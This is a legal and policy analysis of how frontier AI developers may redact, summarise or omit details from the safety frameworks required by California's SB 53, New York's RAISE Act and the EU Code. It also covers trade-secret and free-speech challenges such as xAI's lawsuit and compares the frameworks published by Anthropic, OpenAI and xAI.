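Under the 2025 text, a developer could have removed trade secrets, such as the design of its safety filter, from the public version of its protocol. If the Attorney General or the state's homeland security division had asked for the protocol, the developer would have had to include the trade secrets.

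The 2025 text also set a higher standard for the document itself. It required the protocol to describe the developer's testing procedure "in detail" and to specify protections that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked. A practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* sees many similarities between the old protocol and the new framework, but thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risks. However, the amendment does not require those mitigations to be adequate.

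The public gained something from the amendment. The 2025 text did not require developers to explain their redactions, and it also allowed redactions that protected the privacy of employees or customers. Readers of a New York framework will now get at least a short description of what was redacted, but officials no longer have a right to read the redacted material.

Hochul had made the changes a condition of signing the bill, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she first proposed replacing the whole bill with California's exact wording, and that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI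 Developers* (2026). That objection may explain why she wanted clearer definitions, but it does not explain the loss of access on request, which was one of the bill's more specific provisions.

#### Whether DIGIT can demand the full version

DIGIT has no express power under the amended Act to demand a developer's full framework, but it might be able to create that power through rulemaking. New York Senate bill S. 8828 authorises the office to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements where these would help safety and transparency, such as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

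The clause does not specify whether it means full or published frameworks. DIGIT could argue that it must mean full ones, because the office can already download the published ones. But the 2025 text required developers to send state officials the redacted version, so New York's legislators have asked for copies of public documents before. A developer could also argue that the legislature removed a clause giving officials access to the full version, and that DIGIT should not restore it by rule. The confidentiality clause supports the developer too, because it exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the public records law but does not mention frameworks, which suggests that the legislature did not expect DIGIT to hold confidential ones.

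DIGIT might also try to use its registration form to obtain a framework. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office". Read alone, that phrase could cover a framework, but a court might well limit it to information like the items listed after it, which are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Each company must also name someone to receive inquiries from DIGIT, but the Act does not expressly require that person to answer them.

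A rule that explicitly asked for unredacted frameworks could therefore be challenged, though DIGIT would have a reasonable case. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) lists registration, incident reports and quarterly summaries, but not frameworks, as required submissions to the office.

Infobae reports that a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks. But the centre's programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so its scientists could not judge whether a redacted threshold was sensible.

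Sharing documents between states would not solve this, because New York has no withheld framework text to share. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports. New York could share incident reports and internal-use summaries this way.

#### Minnesota's use of the older design

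The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4532* (2026), a bill posted on 23 March, copies much of New York's earlier 2025 text. The bill would require developers to publish a redacted protocol and send a copy to the state's attorney general, who could request a version redacted "only to the extent required by federal law". It would also ban knowingly misleading omissions and, unlike either New York text, would let people injured by a violation sue.

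The Minnesota bill would apply much more widely. It covers anyone who has trained at least one AI model, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. It also counts $1 million in damage as a "critical harm", compared with $1 billion in New York. A small software company would have to give the attorney general the same access as OpenAI would. This scope would probably make the bill harder to pass, whatever legislators thought of the access clause.

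In April 2026, the Minnesota Legislature still listed only the bill's text as introduced. Supporters would have to reintroduce the bill if it did not pass before the 2025–2026 legislature ended. The bill is evidence that the older design still has supporters, but not that another state has adopted that design.

### Redaction, summary and omission

A developer can keep a detail from the public in three ways. It can redact the detail from a document it otherwise publishes as written, publish a summary and withhold the full text, or never include the detail in the framework.

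Suppose the full version of a framework contains this paragraph, in which Aldermoor Biosecurity is an invented testing firm:

> A model crosses our biological threshold if it scores above 60 percent on our virology test. Nobody may copy the weights of such a model without approval from two of five designated engineers. We expect to train a model that crosses the threshold by September 2027. Aldermoor Biosecurity will repeat the test before we release that model.

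The table shows what a reader might find under each treatment.

| Statement | Redaction | Summary | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60 percent | "scores above [number removed: public safety] on our virology test" | "We test our models for biological risk" | "A model crosses our threshold if it could greatly help a novice" |
| Approval by two of five engineers | "[Control on copying weights removed: cybersecurity]" | "We restrict access to model weights" | "We apply strict access controls" |
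| Forecast of September 2027 | "[Forecast removed: trade secret]" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test by Aldermoor Biosecurity | Unchanged | "Outside experts test our models" | "We use outside testers where appropriate" |
| Visible gap? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the detail in the full version? | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the redacted copy shows the reader that something is missing. A researcher could see that the developer had a numerical threshold and ask why the number was dangerous to publish, and a journalist could ask about the forecast. Someone reading either the summary or the framework that omitted the details would not know whether there was a forecast. The public could not tell these two texts apart, but an official who obtained the full versions could, because only the summarized framework's full version would contain the four details.

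The redacted copy keeps Aldermoor's name because none of the permitted grounds for redaction clearly covers it. The developer might have promised the firm confidentiality, but such a promise is not one of those grounds. A developer that wanted to withhold the name could more easily write "outside testers" from the start. The limits on redaction can therefore encourage developers to omit details from the original, which leaves less for anyone to check.

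#### Whether a summary would satisfy the state laws

Unlike the EU Code, the state laws do not provide for a summarised version of the framework. They call for summaries only in transparency reports and in the confidential reports on internal use. A developer that published only a five-page digest of its 60-page framework would appear to break the law, since it must publish the same framework it implements and complies with.

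The developer might argue that the five pages are its framework and the other 55 are internal procedures. The definition of a framework makes this harder to argue. It covers "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a written rule that two engineers must approve any copying of weights sounds like such a protocol. But California only requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so it can't be meant to contain every instruction to staff. It is unsettled how much a developer can move into internal procedures before its framework stops complying.

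The EU Code requires a forecast, but the state laws do not. If a developer that follows the Code uses the same framework everywhere, it must publish the forecast date in California or find a ground for redacting it. If it writes a separate framework for the American states, it can leave the forecast out without redacting it.

### Whether redacted commitments still bind

A redacted commitment probably still binds the developer. Both state laws require large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks, and both treat redaction as part of publishing a document, so the unpublished passage is still part of the framework. The duty to keep the removed text also supports this reading, since the state would have less use for text that no longer bound the developer.

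In the example, the developer would break its framework if a single engineer approved a copy of the weights, even though the public had never seen the rule requiring two. Either state's Attorney General could seek a penalty, but someone would first have to discover both the rule and the breach. An employee might report them, or they might come out after a theft.

A developer could also weaken the rule while telling the public only that it had changed. If it reduced the required approvals from two to one, and the change was material, it would have to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. But it could redact the new rule for the same reason as the old one and describe the change as "an update to access controls".

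The developer in the omission example has committed itself to much less. The Attorney General would struggle to show that one approval fell short of "strict access controls", or that "where appropriate" required an outside firm to test a particular model. The duty to comply gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because they can be penalised for breaking any exact promise they make. The National Law Review advises companies to make sure their public commitments match their actual testing, approvals and release practices, which a company could do by improving its practices or by promising less.

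### Whether the ban on misleading statements limits thin drafting

Both laws bar frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only large frontier developers face penalties, so a smaller developer could break the first rule without being penalized under these laws.

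The ban can cover a vague statement that gives a false impression. "We apply strict access controls" would be misleading if any of a developer's 300 engineers could copy the weights without asking. "Outside experts test our models" would also be misleading if an outsider had tested only one model, two years earlier. A false description of a redaction could also violate the ban. A developer that redacted an embarrassing passage and labelled it a cybersecurity measure would be making an untrue statement about how it manages risk.

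Omitting a forecast is harder to challenge than publishing a false one, because the framework then makes no claim about the date unless the rest of the text implies that the danger is far off. New York's 2025 text would have helped because it also banned misleading omissions, though only when the developer acted "knowingly". The amendment made deliberate omissions harder to punish, but it also made some careless statements easier to punish, since the current ban can apply to an honest mistake if the statement was unreasonable.

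The list of ten matters is a better check on thin drafting than the ban. A framework with nothing on outside testing would plainly not comply, however truthful the rest was. A single sentence such as "We use outside testers where appropriate" is harder to judge. It arguably describes an approach to outside testing, which may be enough in California. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles outside testing, and the sentence contains hardly any detail.

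Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. The law does not clearly give that choice to any agency. The regulations it authorises concern federal substitutes for California's incident reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model". New York's DIGIT, by contrast, has a general power to make rules and could specify what "in detail" means for each subject. California's Attorney General would have to sue a developer over a framework that lacked detail and persuade a court that it did not comply. SB 53 directs courts to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state's case.

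## What counts as a valid reason to withhold

The California and New York laws let a developer redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They don't allow redactions merely to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The security grounds justify removing specific technical details, such as the questions in a weapons test. Trade secrecy is broader and easier to dispute, because a rival might profit from almost anything a developer writes down.

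### Trade secrets and "sensitive commercial information"

California has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law in force in nearly every state. New York has not, and its courts rely on a definition from the *Restatement of Torts*, a 1939 legal reference work. That definition covers information a business uses that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. The EU's definition comes from Directive 2016/943.

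| | California | New York | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The public, or others who could profit from the information, do not generally know it | Courts weigh how many people inside and outside the business know it, and how easily others could acquire or duplicate it | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it |
| Value | Independent economic value, actual or potential, that comes from the secrecy | Courts weigh its value to the business and competitors, and the cost of developing it | Commercial value that comes from the secrecy |
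| Protection | The owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret | Courts weigh the owner's precautions | Whoever lawfully controls it takes reasonable steps to keep it secret |
| How the test works | Every element must be present | Courts weigh the factors together | Every element must be present |

All three tests would protect a set of virology questions that a developer spent a year writing and shows only to staff and contractors who have promised to keep them secret. None would protect a threshold that the developer has already published, because a secret loses its protection once its owner makes it public.

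State tests for a trade secret differ slightly. Most states exclude information that others could readily work out by proper means, but California's definition omits this exclusion. A developer there could more easily claim a threshold as a trade secret even if rivals might infer it from published test results. New York's courts have traditionally required a business to use the information continuously, and they exclude facts about a single event, such as the terms of a secret bid. A testing method would meet that requirement, but the expected date of one model might not.

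The EU Code's phrase, "sensitive commercial information", is looser than any of these definitions. A developer need not show that the information is valuable because it is secret, or that anyone has tried to protect it. A developer could apply the phrase to the fee it pays an outside evaluator or to a dispute with a business partner. The AI Office could issue guidance limiting the phrase to trade secrets, but a developer could reply that the Code would have used the Directive's term if the two were meant to be equivalent.

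Companies can also claim trade secrecy often if nobody challenges them. Oregon requires drug makers to report on their prices to a state agency and lets them mark information as a trade secret. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports, according to Judge Koh (2025) in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, a federal appeals ruling on the law. The agency may publish a claimed secret if the public interest requires it, but had never done so. The figures do not show how many claims were valid. An Oregon official can at least read the information marked as secret and judge the claim, which no California official can routinely do.

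### Security and public safety

Neither state law sets how dangerous a passage must be before a developer can remove it. A sensible test is whether the passage would help someone steal model weights, defeat a safeguard or build a weapon. For example, stating that model weights are encrypted would not help a thief, who would already assume it, but giving the name and version of the encryption software might, because the thief could look up its known flaws.

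The cybersecurity ground covers the software example, and public safety covers details that would help someone get past a filter or make a pathogen. National security overlaps with both and matters most where a developer has built a test with a government agency and the questions reveal what the government knows about a weapon. The legal compliance ground would also cover classified information, but it extends only to state and federal law, so a developer could not use it to withhold information under a European or Chinese secrecy rule.

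Secrecy can also weaken security. Under an old principle in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A developer that has to hide its entire security design may have a poor one, and hiding it prevents outsiders from pointing out the flaws. The principle fits access controls better than filters on dangerous requests, because knowing how a filter works helps an attacker find its mistakes faster.

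The Code allows signatories to remove text to keep safety and security measures effective. Read literally, this covers the design of a filter but not a passage that would help someone make a weapon without weakening any safeguard. This gap probably does not matter, because signatories only have to publish what is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and publishing instructions for a weapon would increase that risk.

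### What "necessary" adds

The state laws allow only "necessary" redactions, so a passage about cybersecurity qualifies only if publishing it would weaken cybersecurity. A developer would also struggle to justify removing information it has already released elsewhere, or removing a whole paragraph when cutting one product name would be enough.

The bill already contained the word "necessary" in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The bill's reliance on transparency supports reading the word strictly, since generous redactions would defeat the bill's purpose.

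A developer has two good arguments for reading "necessary" more loosely. First, American courts do not always take the word literally. Free-speech law forbids some restrictions that are "more extensive than necessary", yet Koh required only a "reasonable fit" between the Oregon law's aims and its methods. Second, details that may each be safe to publish can be risky in combination. A job title, an office location and the number of people who approve access to the weights could together help a spy work out whom to approach. This second argument is sound, but it could justify removing almost anything unless the developer explains which details combine and how.

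The Code attaches the word to publication instead, so its test favours secrecy where the state laws' test favours disclosure.

### Six kinds of content

For each kind of content, the table gives an invented example and a version that a developer could publish without causing the harm that a valid redaction prevents.

| Content | In the full version | Partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | "A model crosses our biological threshold if it scores above 60 percent on our virology test." | The whole sentence, without the test questions |
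| Questions in a biological-weapons evaluation | 200 questions about growing and handling a dangerous virus | The number of questions, the skills they test, who wrote them and how human experts scored |
| Weight-security control | "Two of these five engineers must approve any copy of the weights", followed by their names | "No single employee can copy the weights." |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | "We expect to train a model in our third biological tier by September 2027." | "We expect to reach our third biological tier within two years." |
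| Reasons for accepting a risk | "Our filter misses 4 percent of dangerous requests, mostly in two languages. We accept this because we ban repeat offenders." | The same reasons and error rate, without naming the languages |
| Official who can halt a release | "Ruth Adeyemi, the chief scientist, can halt any release." | "The chief scientist can halt any release." |

Security is a weak reason for withholding the 60 percent threshold, because the number doesn't help anyone grow a virus or evade a filter. A developer could claim it as a trade secret, but a rival would learn little from the number without the test. The developer would have a much stronger case if the threshold described a dangerous technique, such as a little-known way to make a virus spread more easily. Public safety would then justify removing the technique while leaving a description of the harm, such as "could help a novice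 cause a large outbreak".

The evaluation questions have the strongest claim to secrecy. They could show an attacker which steps are difficult and which mistakes to avoid. Publishing them could also spoil the test, because developers train models on text from the internet and a later model might have memorised the answers. A developer that wrote the questions could also claim them as a trade secret. If an outside firm owns them, the developer would have to rely on public safety, because the trade secret ground protects only the developer's own secrets. Publishing a few harmless samples need not destroy the commercial value of the rest. Koh makes a similar point about secret compilations of data, which may keep much or all of their value after part becomes public.

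Cybersecurity is a strong reason to remove engineers' names from the description of a weight-security control, since a thief would otherwise know whom to bribe or deceive. It is a weaker reason to remove the rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights. Publishing the rule without the names keeps the most important part of the promise, that one dishonest employee cannot take the weights alone. The developer could also state what kind of attacker its controls should stop and whether an outsider has tested them.

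Trade secrecy is the best-fitting reason to withhold the forecast, because rivals could learn from the date when to expect a more capable model. The claim is fairly strong in California and under the EU Directive, but weaker in New York, where a court might treat the date as a fact about a single event. Once the model is on sale, its expected arrival date is worthless to rivals, so a developer that then publishes a new edition of its framework would find it hard to argue that the old redaction was still necessary.

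No single ground justifies withholding all of a developer's reasons for accepting a risk. Public safety is a strong reason to hide the languages in which a filter fails, at least until the developer fixes it, but no reason to hide the judgment that banning repeat offenders makes the remaining risk acceptable. If the developer also wrote that it would lose a particular contract if it delayed, it might remove the customer's name as a trade secret, but it would have a much weaker case for hiding that revenue influenced its decision. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their reasoning when they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results.

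**The official's name** has the weakest commercial claim to being withheld, since rivals gain nothing from it and the person's role may be widely known. A credible threat against the official could justify removing the name on public safety grounds, but privacy alone is not a ground in either state. A developer can usually avoid the question by giving only the job title, because the state laws require it to describe its governance, not to name individuals. The title is enough for an employee or regulator to find out who made a decision.

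### Whether a safety commitment can be a trade secret

A trade secret is valuable because other people do not know it, but customers, governments and a developer's own staff can rely on a safety commitment, such as a promise to delay a release, only if they know about it. Hiding a promise also makes it easier to break. A developer that redacts one as a trade secret would therefore have to explain how its rivals' ignorance of the promise gives it an advantage. Concealing how little it has promised is not the kind of advantage that trade secret law protects.

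The state laws support this argument, because if thresholds, safeguards and release decisions were generally trade secrets, developers would have little left to publish.

Developers can reply that publishing their commitments would give rivals useful information. A threshold such as "the model can do a month of our chip-design work without help" would reveal that the company is working on automated chip design and expects progress. A detailed testing method may have cost millions of dollars to develop, and a rival could copy it for free. A rival that knew exactly when the developer would have to pause could plan a release for that moment.

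American pesticide law offers a way to separate the two. In 1978 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency publish all of manufacturers' health, safety and environmental data, even where they claimed trade secrecy, but exempted other secrets, such as manufacturing and quality-control processes. By analogy, a developer would publish the level of danger at which it will stop and what it will do then, but could withhold a proprietary way of measuring the danger. The analogy is imperfect because readers cannot judge a threshold without knowing something about the test behind it. A threshold of 60 percent could be cautious or reckless, depending on how hard the test is.

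The developers' reply therefore justifies redacting some details of a method, and occasionally of a threshold, but not hiding the commitment itself. For example, the public version could describe the chip-design threshold as "a month of work in one of our engineering fields", which would still commit the developer to a level of capability.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

No court has ruled on a redaction under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The nearest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets.

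xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published a limited summary the next day, which it said did not reveal its trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues.

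#### The trade secret claim

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and a trade secret can count as property. In its complaint, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that compulsory publication was automatically a taking.

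Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claim too general. PPC Land reports that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He found only that the claim was unlikely to succeed on the complaint "as pled" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), so xAI could still win with better evidence.

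The reasoning would also make it harder for a developer to defend a redaction. The claim that "thresholds reveal our research direction" is as general as xAI's, so the developer would probably have to explain, perhaps in a sealed court filing, what a rival could learn from the specific threshold it redacted.

SB 53 is less likely to produce a successful takings claim because it lets developers redact their trade secrets, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve". But the redaction clause might also make it harder for California to require publication of those secrets later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data Monsanto had given the federal government could be a taking if the company submitted the data between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. This did not apply to data submitted later, when the law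 expressly allowed publication. A developer that redacted a trade secret under SB 53 could compare itself to Monsanto in the earlier period. The legislature would lower the risk of a successful claim if it narrowed the redaction clause only for future frameworks.

Koh relied on *Monsanto* when she rejected the drug makers' takings claim against Oregon. She added that companies may have especially weak expectations of secrecy for health and safety information, because governments have long required its disclosure. California could make the same argument about catastrophic risk, though frontier AI lacks the long history of regulation that pesticides and medicines have.

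#### The free-speech claim

xAI also argued that AB 2013 unconstitutionally forces it to speak. This part of the case matters more for safety frameworks, because a redaction clause does not answer it. A developer that won on this ground might not have to publish a framework at all.

The result depends largely on how closely a court examines the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, a disclosure law usually fails.
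- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and does not go further than necessary.
- The most lenient test accepts reasonable requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information. California wants a test of this kind.

Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI products, so AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, which has less First Amendment protection. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use the information. Still, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced more evidence, for instance on whether the summaries help consumers much. He also rejected xAI's argument that the law was too vague, partly because the list of topics makes clear what a summary must contain. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model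 Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

California would have a harder time defending SB 53 as consumer information. A customer might choose a model because its developer tests carefully, but the law mainly protects people who may never use the model. A framework also contains judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, so it is less purely factual than the size of a dataset. Koh cites the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which applied strict scrutiny even to confidential reports to the government. The law in that case required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give opinions about the dangers of its products. California could answer that *NetChoice* involved judgments about which speech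 is harmful, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could also argue that preventing mass death is a stronger interest than informing shoppers.

#### Where the case stands

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in the case, which argues that technology companies control the information people need to judge AI systems as consumers and citizens. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

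A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. Even if it does, a ruling that applies intermediate scrutiny would give other developers a better basis for suing than one that applies the lenient test, and they could ask courts to suspend disclosure duties while their cases continue. *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) notes that xAI has already brought a similar constitutional challenge to Colorado's AI Act.

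The Supreme Court could also change the rules. The drug makers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked it to review the Oregon ruling, objecting to both the free-speech and the takings reasoning. Moreno (2026) reports in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that the justices asked the federal government in June whether they should hear the case. A reversal would remove one of the main precedents on which Bernal relied.

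A loss for California might not end public disclosure of safety frameworks. Koh distinguishes laws like SB 53, which make companies address the public directly, from laws that make them report to an agency, which can then publish what they file. She gives several reasons for treating the second kind more leniently, though she did not have to decide the point and *NetChoice* shows that such laws can fail too. A state that could no longer make developers post their frameworks could require them to file the frameworks with an agency instead. It could ask for the full versions and decide which redactions were necessary before publishing the rest.

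## How developers have divided their documents

The largest developers have responded to the different disclosure rules mainly by choosing what to write and which document to put it in. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate document for legal compliance, while Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have one framework each. Only OpenAI tells readers that its public text summarises a fuller one. There are no known marked redactions in any of these companies' frameworks.

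### Four possible designs

A developer can write one public document that meets the EU Code and both state laws, post it online and send the AI Office the link. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for most of such a document. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, based the August 2025 edition on the EU Code and added passages for SB 53 in November, including a section on reports about the internal use of models. A key shows whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules, but the two sets overlap enough to fit in one document.

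With a single document, readers have every promise in one place, and the public sees everything the AI Office sees. But the developer has to publish everything the most demanding regime requires, including the forecast of higher risk tiers required by the EU, or find a ground for redacting it. Any voluntary promise the developer adds to the document also becomes enforceable under the state laws.

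A developer could publish the general text of its framework and put sensitive details in confidential annexes. The public part might read "Annex C sets out who must approve any copy of the weights", and the AI Office would receive Annex C. Readers would learn that a rule exists and what it concerns, much as they would from a well-labelled redaction. The developer would have to keep the texts consistent and send the annexes through a secure channel. In California, an annex with rules for managing catastrophic risk would probably count as part of the framework, so the developer would also need a permitted reason to withhold it.

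A separate compliance document leaves the developer freer to make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework" but not for breaking its other published policies, although the ban on misleading statements covers both. In the voluntary policy, the developer might promise that two engineers will approve any copying of the model's weights, while promising only "access controls" in the compliance document. Readers then have to work out which promise the state can enforce, and the developer has to revise two documents whenever its practice changes.

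Finally, a developer can write a full framework for the regulator and publish a shorter version. This suits a company that wants to be candid with officials without justifying each removal to the public. The public version doesn't mark what was removed. In California, the developer has to present the shorter version as its whole framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a framework that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems.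 The framework sets capability tiers for these risks and describes Anthropic's safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents.

Anthropic said that it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". The older Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

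The two documents also cover different risks. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the policy's thresholds as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, which the better-known policy omits.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories to the EU Code must always consider, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Its inclusion in Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that Anthropic also uses the framework for the EU. The December announcement does not specify whether the AI Office gets the same text or a longer one.

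#### The changelog and the withdrawn versions

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how far developers disclose changes to their frameworks, reproduces the compliance framework's changelog.

| Version | Date | Changes that Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | New risk tiers in all four categories, including the first, "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation |
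| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | New thresholds for automated research and development and for novel chemical or biological weapons; minor changes of terminology |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Another new threshold for automated research and development, to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy; minor corrections of terminology |

Anthropic changed the automated research threshold twice in seven weeks. The changelog gives a general reason for each change. The June change, for example, was meant to better reflect the underlying threat model and clarify how the threshold works in practice. The changelog does not include the old or new wording, so readers cannot tell from it whether the threshold became stricter or looser.

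Comparing the editions would answer that, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal hosting the document, so only people who saved copies can still compare them. SB 53 does not require developers to keep old editions online. Anthropic has gone slightly further than the law by promising a changelog as well as the justification due within 30 days of a material update.

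The history of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is easier for the public to check than that of the document California can enforce. Zhu retrieved all nine versions of the policy, and Anthropic had published marked-up comparisons for five of the revisions, though not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

#### The security audits

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to develop plans for auditing its security programme. The company expected these to include independent validation of its threat modelling, sample checks on whether its controls worked, and tests by expert attackers with recognised track records. Anthropic dropped the passage from version 3.0, published in February 2026. Zhu found a shorter counterpart in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed"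 and mentions penetration tests and incident exercises. Anthropic did not direct readers there in its account of the February revision.

Zhu classifies this as a commitment that moved from one document to the other, but it is a close call. The new passage lacks both the sample checks and the standard for the expert attackers, and Zhu first coded the commitment as removed. Only the July edition of the compliance framework is available, so it is also unclear whether the new passage existed when Anthropic dropped the old one.

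The move made the commitment vaguer but easier to enforce in principle. California could now seek a penalty if no independent party reviewed the controls, but it could not insist on sample checks because the new passage does not mention them.

### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety & Security Framework under the EU Code. The Safety & Security Framework is the document for the AI Office and is not public. OpenAI also keeps its public, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

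OpenAI's public document serves as both a summary of a longer document and the company's framework under California's SB 53, which raises the question of whether a summary can satisfy that law. OpenAI could argue that the public document is its complete framework and that the longer one adds only what the EU requires. Anyone judging that argument would need both texts, and California has no routine way to get the longer one.

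OpenAI's public document is 20 pages long. It sets three numbered tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. The second tier for biological and chemical threats closely matches the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The document sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

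OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, detailed logging and "multi-party approval" as security measures for model weights, but doesn't state how many people must approve access or who they are. It also refers to two internal plans for responding to safety and cybersecurity incidents, but only outlines their procedures. This is the closest it comes to a confidential annex.

In its SB 53 framework, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for details of how it decides on deployment. It is unsettled whether this reference makes the appendix part of the framework that OpenAI must follow under SB 53. If it does, a change to the voluntary policy could also count as a change to the SB 53 framework.

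The two documents also measure danger differently. The compliance document covers four risks and uses numbered tiers, while OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and uses the levels "High" and "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used the voluntary scale for one of the company's most serious public warnings, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. The compliance document does not explain how its tiers relate to "Critical", so readers have to compare the definitions to work out which tier the warning implies.

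### xAI's change of framework

xAI has rewritten its framework since SB 53 took effect, and the new text is less specific in several places. In the edition of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) states that the framework complies with SB 53. In the edition of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer mentions the California law and uses the vocabulary of the EU Code, with footnotes to its Safety and Security chapter.

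| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law or code named | SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act |
| Condition for release: biology and chemistry | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin |
| Condition for release: honesty | The model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of lying under pressure | Risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin |
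| Tests for dangerous knowledge and skills | Four public tests, by name | No names |
| Steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that the filters target | Listed | Not listed |
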